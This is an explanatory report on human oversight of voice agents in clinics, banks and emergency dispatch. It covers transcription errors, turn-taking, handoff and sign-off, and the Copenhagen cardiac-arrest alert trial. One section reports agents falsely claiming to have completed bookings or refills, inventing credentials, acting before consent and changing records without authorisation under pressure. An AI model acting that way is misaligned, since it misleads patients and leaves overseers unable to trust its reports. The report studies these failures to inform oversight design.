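# Human oversight of voice agents in emergency services, healthcare and compliance work

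## What is a voice agent, and where can a person oversee it?

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a person, usually by telephone, and may act on what the person says, for example by booking an appointment or updating a record. Police forces use voice agents on non-emergency lines, health services use them to phone patients after surgery, and debt collectors use them to call debtors. Voice agents are one kind of speech-driven system, a wider class that takes live or recorded speech as input and includes software that listens to a call without speaking.

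Organisations that use voice agents for serious work usually keep a person somewhere in the process to catch mistakes. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested five commercial systems on deliberately hard simulated calls, and each completed between 36% and 45% of them. How much a person can catch depends on where they are in the process and what the system lets them see.

### One call, step by step

In an invented example, a clinic's voice agent phones a patient two days after an operation. The patient was prescribed fifteen milligrams of a painkiller but misread the label and has been taking fifty. When the agent asks about the dose, the patient says fifty.

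The clinic's agent is a cascaded pipeline. Speech recognition turns the patient's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into speech. The telephone line removes the higher frequencies of the patient's voice before speech recognition starts. A detector then has to distinguish a pause from the end of the patient's speech, and it can mistake either for the other.

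Speech recognition records what a caller says but not how they say it. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied calls made by a clinical phone agent from Ufonia, the company where most of them work. In that agent, hesitation, strain and pauses are lost before the language model starts to reason. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but annotators who could hear the calls judged only one of them frustrated, a difference that a reader could not find in the transcript. About 59% of patient turns in these calls were one or two words long, so the text often contained few other clues.

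In the invented call, the recogniser turns "fifty" into "fifteen". The language model receives only text. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) describes how that text can be garbled or broken into fragments, but here it is fluent and the number matches the prescription. The model therefore writes a reassuring reply and issues a tool call, a structured instruction to another piece of software, to record the dose as correct and book a routine call for next week. The tool call contains only a drug, a number and a date, so if the patient sounded unsure, the clinic's records won't show it.

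A voice agent can also make tool calls too soon. *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed*, a product note from the speech technology company Deepgram, explains that the company's agent starts preparing a reply before speech recognition has confirmed that the caller is done. The agent held back its audio until that confirmation but sent tool calls immediately, so it could book an appointment before the caller had finished the sentence. Developers can now turn on a setting that holds tool calls until the confirmation too.

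Finally, the synthesiser speaks the reply. It can get a code or an amount wrong even when the written reply is correct, and *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking only the transcript will not catch this. The patient hears that fifteen milligrams is the right dose and may not notice the number.

### Why a pause costs so much

Having a nurse approve each reply or action before it happens might work in a text chat, but it is harder in speech, where the usual gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts that gap near the limit of human reaction time.

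Voice agents are already much slower than that. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight rates and timed the replies from the listener's end (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*). The median wait was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and a tool call added about one second. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a faster cascade, which takes about three quarters of a second to produce its first sound.

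It is less certain how long a delay people will tolerate. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to agents in virtual reality with delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds. The experience worsened beyond four seconds, and fillers such as "Hmm, one moment" improved only how quick the agent seemed. These results might not apply to telephone calls, and a patient may wait more willingly for a nurse than for a museum guide. But if four seconds is a rough ceiling, an overseer has about one second to read, judge and click, because turns with a tool call already took about three seconds in the freight tests.

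Some newer models avoid part of this problem by taking audio in and producing audio directly. In principle, this preserves the speaker's delivery, though the model may not make good use of it. These models may also handle numbers better. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured an error rate of about 3% on spoken amounts for GPT-Live, an OpenAI model of this kind, against about 13% for the two cascades. GPT-Live can also keep talking while a separate model handles a tool call, so the caller need not wait in silence while a person decides whether to approve an action.

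With a direct-audio model, the overseer loses a reliable text to inspect. A cascade's language model works from the transcript itself, but a direct-audio model's transcript comes from a separate process and can arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, calls this transcript only a "rough guide" to what the user said. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends the cascade for builders who want to inspect each stage or have an answer approved before it is spoken.

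### Five places for a person

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because the person can still act before the output takes effect. On a phone call, the person has only a few seconds to act, so organisations also have people oversee the agent before and after the call.

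A clinic can limit in advance which calls the agent may take. The person who sets the limit has weeks to decide but sees only test results and a list of call types, not individual callers. If the clinic reserves every conversation about strong painkillers for nurses, the mistake over the dose can't happen. Such limits can fully prevent harm, but only from dangers that somebody foresaw. The test results may also overstate the agent's reliability, because an agent that handles a call well in a demonstration may fail the same call later. Bogavelli and colleagues ran twelve systems through each test scenario five times. They compared the share of scenarios that a system passed at least once with its estimated chance of passing all five times, and the median gap was 44 percentage points.

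Limits set in advance can also apply to single actions. In an example from the software company Pydantic's documentation, a voice agent may issue refunds of up to $100 by itself, but must offer to connect the caller with a person for larger requests. Nobody has to wait for an approver. However, the rule only checks the number in the tool call, so a similar rule against doses above fifteen milligrams would allow the tool call for the invented patient.

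In live monitoring, a person follows the call as it happens and can take over. A nurse listening to the audio hears "fifty" and has two or three seconds to stop the reply, or the rest of the call to correct it. Either is enough because the patient is still on the line. A nurse reading a live transcript, perhaps to follow several calls at once, sees "fifteen" and has no reason to step in. Text usually runs slightly ahead of speech, and OpenAI describes automated checks that use this lead to cut off a forbidden reply before the caller hears it, but the lead is too short to help a human reader much.

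Handoff is the transfer of a live call from the agent to a person. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes a system in which a phrase such as "connect me to a representative" triggers the handoff, and the telephone provider then rings a fixed number or puts the caller in a queue. The person who picks up can talk to the caller for as long as the caller stays on the line, so there is usually still time to prevent harm. The trigger is the weak point. EDPS's list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that automated systems will pass control to people in unusual cases, since many cannot reliably tell when a case is beyond their abilities. The invented call looks ordinary to the agent, so the agent has no reason to transfer it.

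If the patient asks to speak to a nurse about something else, the nurse will probably receive the conversation history or a summary, with "fifteen" in it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at handoffs in products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce and found that the products pass on the context without any documented test of whether the person receiving it has understood it. A nurse who relies on the summary instead of asking about the dose again will not catch the error.

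With sign-off, a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. OpenAI's toolkit can pause a tool call and show the approver the name of the action and its details, in this case "painkiller, fifteen milligrams, as prescribed". The approver has seconds to decide if the caller is waiting, or hours if the entry can wait until after the call. Sign-off can keep a bad entry out of the record, but this one looks right, so the approver may miss the error. The agent has also already spoken its reassurance by then, unless the clinic holds every reply for approval and accepts the silences this causes during the call.

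*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, offers a compromise in which the agent asks a person a short question and uses a default answer if no reply comes in time. This avoids long pauses in the call, but when the overseer is busy, the agent acts on the default, so someone has to choose that default as carefully as they would a limit set in advance.

The last stage is sampled review, in which people check a selection of calls after they have ended. With no caller waiting, reviewers can replay the audio and compare it with the prescription, which gives them the best chance of noticing "fifty", if a recording exists. (OpenAI's toolkit leaves audio out of its local conversation history unless the developer asks for it.) A review that evening might still lead to a phone call before the patient's next dose, but a month later it can only protect other patients. A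 person or a system must also choose which calls to check because, as Michael and colleagues note, no service can review every one by hand.

In most versions of this story, whether the person hears the patient's voice or reads the machine's account of it affects the outcome more than when they step in. An organisation can combine several arrangements. EDPS (2026) advises matching them to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe oversight where a decision could seriously affect someone's rights.

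### Systems that only listen

Some of the best evidence on how people work with voice agents comes from systems that don't speak. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It transcribed the audio and ran the text through a classifier, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes, and it gave no reasons for its predictions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software. It recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, and when the probability passed a threshold, the dispatcher could be shown an alert, which they were free to ignore.

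When software only listens, a person handles every call, so researchers can compare the software alone, the person alone and the two together. When a voice agent runs the whole conversation, researchers usually have no human performance on the same call to compare it with. If listening software misses something, the dispatcher still hears the caller and the ordinary service continues, whereas a voice agent's mistake reaches the caller directly. Results from listening systems are therefore good evidence on whether people act on a machine's warnings, but weaker evidence on whether they would notice an error in a call they took no part in.

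Three measures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true, and it matters most to the person looking at the screen. The table applies these measures to the 169,049 Copenhagen calls that the software processed. The bottom row comes from the trial's own counts. The rows above it are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages. Blomberg and colleagues report 5,847 alerts in total, over 500 more than those percentages imply. With that total, about 16% of alerts would have been true, slightly fewer than in the table.

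| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Sensitivity was 85.0% (944 of 1,110) and specificity was 97.4% (163,573 of 167,939). But positive predictive value was 17.8% (944 of 5,310), so more than four in five alerts were false.

This happened because cardiac arrests are rare, making up only about 0.7% of the calls. The false alert rate was only 2.6%, but it applied to the nearly 168,000 calls without an arrest, while the high sensitivity applied to the 1,110 calls with one. If one call in ten had been an arrest, the same detector would have been right in about 78% of its alerts. At the Copenhagen rate and with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity above 99.4% for even half of its alerts to be right.

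Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but increase missed arrests. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event that a clinic or a bank might want software to detect in its calls.

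People who work with such output can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A standard definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not detect it, and errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation. Alert non-compliance is failure to act on a machine's warning, whether the warning is right or wrong. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines compliance by what the user does, not why, and non-compliance here likewise implies no blame. A Copenhagen dispatcher who disregarded a random alert would have been right about four times in five.

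## What errors do voice agents make that a person might need to catch?

A reviewer can only catch an error that shows up in the material they have, which is often just a transcript. Some errors are obvious in a transcript, such as a phrase that repeats dozens of times. Others show up only in the audio or the log of tool calls. The hardest errors to catch leave a transcript that reads normally, as when "fifty" became "fifteen" in the clinic's call.

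### Misheard numbers, names and negations

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate (WER). To calculate it, someone compares the machine's text with a correct transcript, counts the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) weighs every word equally, so a recogniser with a low average can still lose the few words that matter. If a patient says "I have no pain" and the recogniser drops "no", the transcript reverses what the patient reported, and a reviewer who reads "I have pain" has no reason to doubt it. The WER is 25%, one error in four words, which is the same as if the recogniser had dropped "the" from "I have the tablets" and left the meaning intact.

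Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well WER and similar metrics track clinical harm. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, the phone-agent company. Half of their 42 conversations were real calls that Ufonia's agent, Dora, made to patients after cataract surgery, and the other half were mock consultations with a family doctor. They ran each set through a commercial recogniser and selected 298 patient utterances that it had got at least slightly wrong. Two clinicians then judged whether someone who could read only the transcript would have misunderstood the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. That reader's position is close to that of a reviewer who works from transcripts.

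The clinicians chose the same label 79% of the time before they met to settle their differences, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error had minimal impact or none. Most of the errors were harmless. The metrics were poor at picking out the others, since harmless and significant errors generally got similar scores. Metrics that compare the meaning of two sentences did best, WER was less consistent, and metrics that count shared phrases did worst. The sample can't show how often harmful errors occur, because the researchers chose utterances with many mistakes (the average WER was about 51%).

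Ellis and colleagues also tuned an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, to imitate the clinicians. On 50 test examples, it matched the agreed labels 90% of the time, compared with 94% for one clinician and 80% for the other. The judge received the correct transcript along with the machine's, so a clinic could use it to choose between speech recognisers, but not to find errors in new calls unless a person had already transcribed them.

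When a voice agent acts on speech, the harm from a transcription error also depends on which word is wrong. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) tested a small language model on 594 spoken requests, each of which required either the right tool call or none. The model succeeded 82.3% of the time with correct transcripts. With transcripts from three speech recognisers, including OpenAI's freely available Whisper, it succeeded 71.9% to 74.9% of the time, even though the recognisers got only 6% to 8% of words wrong.

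They then edited one word at a time in 210 of the correct transcripts. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" both give a WER of 20%, but only the new number sets the wrong temperature. The table shows how many tool calls each kind of edit broke, how many it happened to fix, and the net loss in percentage points. The last column gives results from the same test with a second small model.

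| Word changed | Calls broken | Calls fixed | Net loss | Net loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Word that signals what the caller wants | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other detail the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
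| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

In nearly half of the broken calls, the model chose the right tool but filled in a wrong value, and the error looks like any other entry in the log. The speech was synthetic, and both models were small by current standards. A stronger model might recover more often, for instance by asking the caller to confirm. But if 32 is as plausible as 22, a model that receives only text can't determine from it which one the caller said.

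Agents have even more trouble with names and codes. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), four configurations of commercial voice agents collected details such as phone numbers, email addresses and drug names from a simulated caller. An agent passed a task only if it stored the exact value on an ordinary line, on a noisy one and in a call with interruptions. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, but the voice agents passed between 14% and 41%. They passed 60% of the tasks involving dates and under 2% of those involving medications. However, they had no list of drugs to choose from, and a clinic could supply one.

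The agents often checked a value by reading it back or asking for a spelling, but only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked were fixed, because agents often repeated the mistake or replaced it with a new one. A read-back on its own is therefore weak evidence that the agent got the value right. A transcript can help because it usually includes the caller's correction, which a reviewer can compare with the stored value. When Ray and Barres gave the agents a fixed procedure for spelling, reading back and correcting, success rose to between 37% and 54%, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

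### Unequal error rates

Recognisers make these errors more often for some speakers than for others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate (WER) of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary could not explain it.

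Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of prompts. Every model made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both figures are far below those of 2020, but the ratio between them is about three to one, up from just under two to one. This comparison is rough because the recordings differ.

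A newer or larger model isn't always fairer. Whisper large-v3 nearly closed the gap between Black and white speakers in the same tests, but its WER on Indian-accented English was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for a smaller Whisper model. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) followed 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents had not reliably narrowed. The WER for a minority accent sometimes rose between generations, by as much as 65 percentage points. An organisation that upgrades its recogniser therefore needs to retest it on its own callers' accents.

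Ginjala and colleagues found that the age group with the most errors depended on the type of model. Differences by speakers' first language were large, especially for Whisper. For languages other than English, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The model got about 7.5% of characters wrong in a typical language, but at least 15% wrong in 23 of the 58.

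Accents can also affect whether an agent completes its task. When Bogavelli and colleagues repeated some of their test calls with a French accent, the share of tasks that cascaded pipelines completed fell by 10 percentage points on average. Adding café noise increased the drop to 19 points. The direct-audio models lost less than 5 points with both, though the test covered only three such models.

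Agents don't seem to take more care with voices they handle poorly. In the tests by Ray and Barres, each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with its worst synthetic voice than with its best, but no agent checked values more often with its worst one. A transcript doesn't show a caller's accent, so reviewers who only read transcripts may never notice that the errors affect the same group of people.

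### Invented text

Speech recognisers can also write sentences that nobody said. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings from a database on aphasia, a language impairment. Zolkepli recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and that 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

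Whisper invents text because the part that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains little or no speech, the model writes whatever text is likely. When Zolkepli played Whisper large-v3 clips with no speech, it wrote words for 62% of the clips of quiet room noise and 97% of the music clips. The problem matters well beyond this one model, since developers download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month and have used Whisper's output to train other recognisers.

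Those clips were a harsh test, and ordinary calls should produce fewer errors. A search for blatant cases (long repetitions, or words where a detector found no speech) found problems in only about 0.4% of clips from corporate conference calls, compared with 55% for noisy YouTube audio. Hold music, a television in the background or a patient who needs time to answer could make errors more likely on a telephone call, though none of these studies measured that directly.

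Since 2024, researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that had caused them in the aphasia study, though it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten. Recognisers built around a full language model also do better in some conditions. On Indian-accented speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted extra words at a rate of 9.6%, while all five newer models stayed below 3.1%. But *HALAS* (2026), a collection of real recordings in which people marked the invented text, still found such text in the output of all seven modern recognisers tested.

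Training a model not to invent words can also make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 9% of clips with non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for large-v3, but it also missed most of the phrases that people really said and deleted 58% of the clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli got a better balance by training on recordings with and without the same stock phrases. This cut the rate of invented text over room noise from 62% to 2% and improved the recovery of real phrases, but the model still wrote words for nearly half of the difficult real recordings without speech.

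A careful reader can spot some of the text that the recogniser invents. Many inventions are stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching", and repetitive loops are obvious. But only someone who plays the recording will find an invented sentence that is fluent and fits the conversation. In one example from Ginjala and colleagues, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Finding speech that the recogniser has deleted also requires playing the recording.

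### Background sounds and clipped speech

Even a transcript that records the caller's words accurately leaves out most other sounds. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) built 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. In another, a ship asks for a routine radio check while a faint mayday call is audible. Whisper's transcripts omitted 35 of the 36 second voices and 11 of the 13 background events. Transcripts can also leave out a caller's frustration. A reviewer who reads these transcripts sees a routine request that the agent appears to have handled correctly.

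Voice agents often fail to act on warning sounds, even when they process the audio directly. When the sound called for a protective step, the 28 audio models carried out the routine request in 41% of calls, compared with 58% for a pipeline that only read the words. All four leading models could identify the beeping monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none placed the hold that utility rules require. Overseers therefore can't assume that an agent that recognises a danger will pass the call to a person. Most of the audio was synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real calls.

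Background speech can make an agent respond to something it should have ignored. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of 136 works, that an agent can understand a command, choose the right tool and still fail because the command came from a bystander. Unless the transcript identifies the speakers, the command looks like the caller's.

Clipped speech is sometimes easier to spot. When noise covers a drug name, the transcript often has an odd or missing word there, which a reader who knows the subject may notice. Very short replies are more of a problem, because many of the cascaded pipelines that Bogavelli and colleagues tested often failed to respond to short answers or spelled-out letters. If a caller's "no" never reaches the transcript, the reader sees only that the agent went ahead.

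### Mistimed turns

A voice agent can cut callers off by mistaking a pause for the end of a turn, or wait so long that they wonder whether the line is dead. Bogavelli and colleagues scored turn-taking from timestamps on a scale from 0 to 1. Direct-audio models scored about 0.82 and cascades between 0.28 and 0.58. The three most accurate cascades averaged more than five seconds to reply when they had to make a tool call.

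Teaching an agent to use tools can make its timing worse. Negi and colleagues describe a system that started talking during 53% of callers' pauses before its developers trained it to make tool calls, and during 68% afterwards. Among the clinic's patients, those who stop to think, look for a label or catch their breath are probably most at risk.

A plain transcript contains no timing, so a reviewer has to infer timing errors from half-finished answers and repeated questions. If a caller talks over the agent, the transcript may still include the agent's whole reply, including a warning the caller never heard. Silencing the agent also doesn't necessarily cancel a tool call that is already running. Negi and colleagues examined three published system reports in detail, and none measured whether the task was still in the right state after an interruption.

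### Invented facts and wrong actions

Some errors come from the language model rather than the audio. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as health assistants in typed conversations with simulated patients. The weakest model frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a refill when it had made no tool call. Weak models also made up pharmacy details, doctors' credentials and references to clinical trials. The strongest models never claimed to have completed a task without a matching tool call, and they failed the standards for clinical safety and for carrying out tasks correctly in about 1% to 3% of conversations.

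Phone agents may not always use the strongest models, because speed matters more on a call. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, the two cascades with quick replies ran on fairly small language models and passed the accuracy standard in only about 21% of calls. Agents can also complete a task but misinform the caller. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks but averaged only 0.36 out of 1 on a measure of faithfulness to the company's policies and data, which covers mistakes such as quoting the wrong fee.

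A voice agent may say "I've booked that for you" when it hasn't. The transcript shows what the agent said, but only the tool log shows whether it made the booking. Software can compare the two on every call. Invented facts take more work to catch because the reviewer has to know the policy or look it up.

Agents also make wrong or unrequested tool calls. *SpeechGym* (2026) compared the same kind of agent in speech and in text and found misheard values in 32% of spoken runs and 2% of typed ones. A misheard order number can make a tool call fail, and the agent may then retry the same call until the conversation runs out of time. These failures are easy to find in a log, but a misheard value that happens to be valid produces no error. In the same study, the agent sometimes gave in to an insistent, emotional caller and changed a record without authorisation, although the study did not count how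 often.

In the typed health conversations, some agents acted before the patient had agreed, and one patient asked whether the agent had really sent the request. Other agents confirmed the wrong time, because the booking tool returned the nearest free slot and they didn't check it against the time the patient had asked for. A reviewer with the transcript and the tool log can catch both errors by checking that the patient consented before the action and that the booking matches the request. This only works if the transcript is right, which it wasn't in the clinic's call.

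### How often whole calls succeed

Benchmarks that run entire calls show how these errors add up. To pass on accuracy in EVA-Bench, an agent had to complete the task, follow its instructions and speak the details correctly. To pass on experience, it had to take turns well, keep its answers short and move the conversation along. None of the 12 systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested passed more than half of its calls on both. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. The most accurate system, a cascade, passed 50% of calls on accuracy but fewer than 1% on experience.

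The newer test by Ray and Barres gives an idea of which errors are most common when an agent takes down details. Two people reviewed 90 failed calls and attributed 81 of the failures to the agent. They classed 42 of these as transcription errors, 16 as errors of logic, 6 as failures to detect when someone was speaking and 2 as cases of the agent making something up. They couldn't agree on the other 15. For this kind of call, a reviewer's time is probably best spent comparing the recording with the stored value.

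Both benchmarks left out GPT-Live, which misheard few amounts in the freight tests, so the best current agents may do better than these results suggest. But there are also reasons to expect worse results on real calls. According to Negi and colleagues, only 5 of the 21 benchmarks that test tool use or task outcomes include real human speech, and only 13 of 91 evaluations of any kind check what the agent actually changed or did. The simulated caller in *τ-Elicitation* spells accurately whenever the agent asks and corrects every faulty read-back, which someone two days out of surgery can't be expected to do.

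## Do emergency dispatchers do better with a machine listening in?

In a trial by Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised slightly more cardiac arrests when listening software alerted them, but the difference could have been due to chance. On its own, the software found more arrests than the dispatchers did. The trial is still weak evidence that dispatchers failed to take advantage of the software, because the alerts had little room to help, most of them were false, and the trial was too small to detect the kind of benefit they could realistically have brought.

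In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) before the ambulance arrives. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without CPR and defibrillation, according to *Race against time*, a doctoral thesis on Swedish dispatch centres (Byrsell, 2024).

### The Copenhagen trial

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software monitored emergency calls but, unlike a voice agent, never spoke to callers. When its running estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest passed the threshold, the system randomly either alerted the dispatcher or only logged the time. Dispatchers who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had detected a likely arrest, or even whether it was running. Its servers couldn't handle the load, so it processed only about three quarters of the 226,130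 calls received.

The alert appeared prominently on the main screen of the dispatchers, who were all nurses or paramedics. If they chose to heed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls with alerts, then excluded 4,588 of them. In 4,283 of the excluded calls, the patient was not in cardiac arrest. They excluded the other 305 for reasons such as CPR that had started before the call. Reviewers who didn't know which dispatchers had seen an alert then went through the recordings of the remaining 654 calls, all confirmed arrests.

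| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed it | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, the P value was .15, so a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if alerts had no effect.

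The software typically suspected an arrest well before the dispatcher did, but alerts made little difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert took another 20 seconds on average, while those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

The table also shows a larger problem that the alert wasn't designed to solve. Dispatchers recognised more than nine in ten of these arrests but gave CPR instructions in fewer than two thirds of them. The caller couldn't get to the patient in 25 of the 654 calls, too few to explain the gap.

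### Machine and dispatchers across all calls

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the software with dispatchers on all the calls it processed. The dispatchers' counts below are approximate, as are the software's.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |
| Arrests found, of 1,110 | 944 | 860 |
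| False alarms | 4,366 | 672 |

The software found about 84 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers and raised about 3,700 more false alarms, or about 44 for each extra arrest found. Whether that makes it better depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

The software's lead over dispatchers may also have been shrinking. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, reports the developers' earlier test of the software on recorded Copenhagen calls from 2014. The software's sensitivity was 84.1%, almost the same as in the trial, but the dispatchers' was only 72.5%, and just a third of the arrests they suspected were real. By 2018 and 2019 the dispatchers seem to have become better at both finding arrests and avoiding false alarms, though the two studies may have counted cases slightly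 differently.

Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded the software. They add the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with an alert on the screen to the 32 missed while the system suppressed the alert. This total covers only the 654 arrests in the trial. The figure of 84 covers all 1,110 arrests and is a net difference, the number that only the software recognised minus the number that only dispatchers recognised.

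Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of arrests in the trial but only 77.5% overall, partly because these percentages also have different denominators. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, which are probably easier for people to recognise too, because the caller has usually said something that points to an arrest. The 77.5% also includes about 166 arrests that the software missed.

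That can't be the full explanation, though. Dispatchers recognised about 92% of the arrests in the two trial groups combined. At that rate, they would have recognised about 866 of the 944 arrests that the software flagged, but they recognised only 860 arrests in total. So either the flagged arrests that the researchers dropped were harder to recognise than the ones they kept, or the two analyses counted recognition differently. In either case, the trial's 654 arrests are a favourable sample for dispatchers, and alerts might help more on the calls the trial left out.

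### Did dispatchers waste a better machine?

The trial can't show that the software recognised cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, because it included only calls that had triggered an alert. The software had therefore flagged all 654 arrests in the trial, and the trial excluded any that a dispatcher recognised but the software missed. Blomberg and colleagues show the software ahead of dispatchers throughout the call, but part of that lead comes from how the calls were selected.

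The trial was also designed to detect an improvement that turned out to be impossible. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that they would need 712 cardiac arrests to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition with alerts would have improved on that by only 9.5 points.

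A smaller benefit remains quite possible. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 1.6 percentage points and a gain of 6.8, by a standard calculation from the trial's counts. If alerts did raise recognition by the observed 2.6 points, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in four chance of getting a statistically significant result. A gain of that size across all the flagged arrests would have meant about 25 more recognised over the 16 months. The same dispatchers also took calls with and without alerts. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and done better on the other calls, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

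Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert, so Blomberg and colleagues' conclusion that dispatchers "did not comply with alerts" needs some qualification. Not complying with an alert could have led dispatchers to miss an arrest only in the other 22 cases, though it may also have delayed recognition by some seconds in the 296.

Over the same period, dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts, many of them for people who were seriously ill. Across both groups, nearly two thirds of the calls with false alerts received the full response for a cardiac arrest anyway. In the remaining 1,519, following the alert would have meant sending a full response that the dispatcher had judged unnecessary, or about 28 unneeded responses for each of the 54 additional arrests. When an alert contradicted the dispatcher's own judgement, it was right only about 3% of the time.

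A dispatch service might still want dispatchers to obey the machine. The 1,519 extra responses come to about three a day for a city region of 1.8 million people, and would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. In return, the service would have recognised three or four more arrests a month. About 12% of people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital in Sweden survive, according to Byrsell. If Danish survival is similar, the 54 arrests might have meant a handful of additional survivors, or one for every few hundred extra responses. A service with vehicles to spare might accept that, but one that regularly runs out might not.

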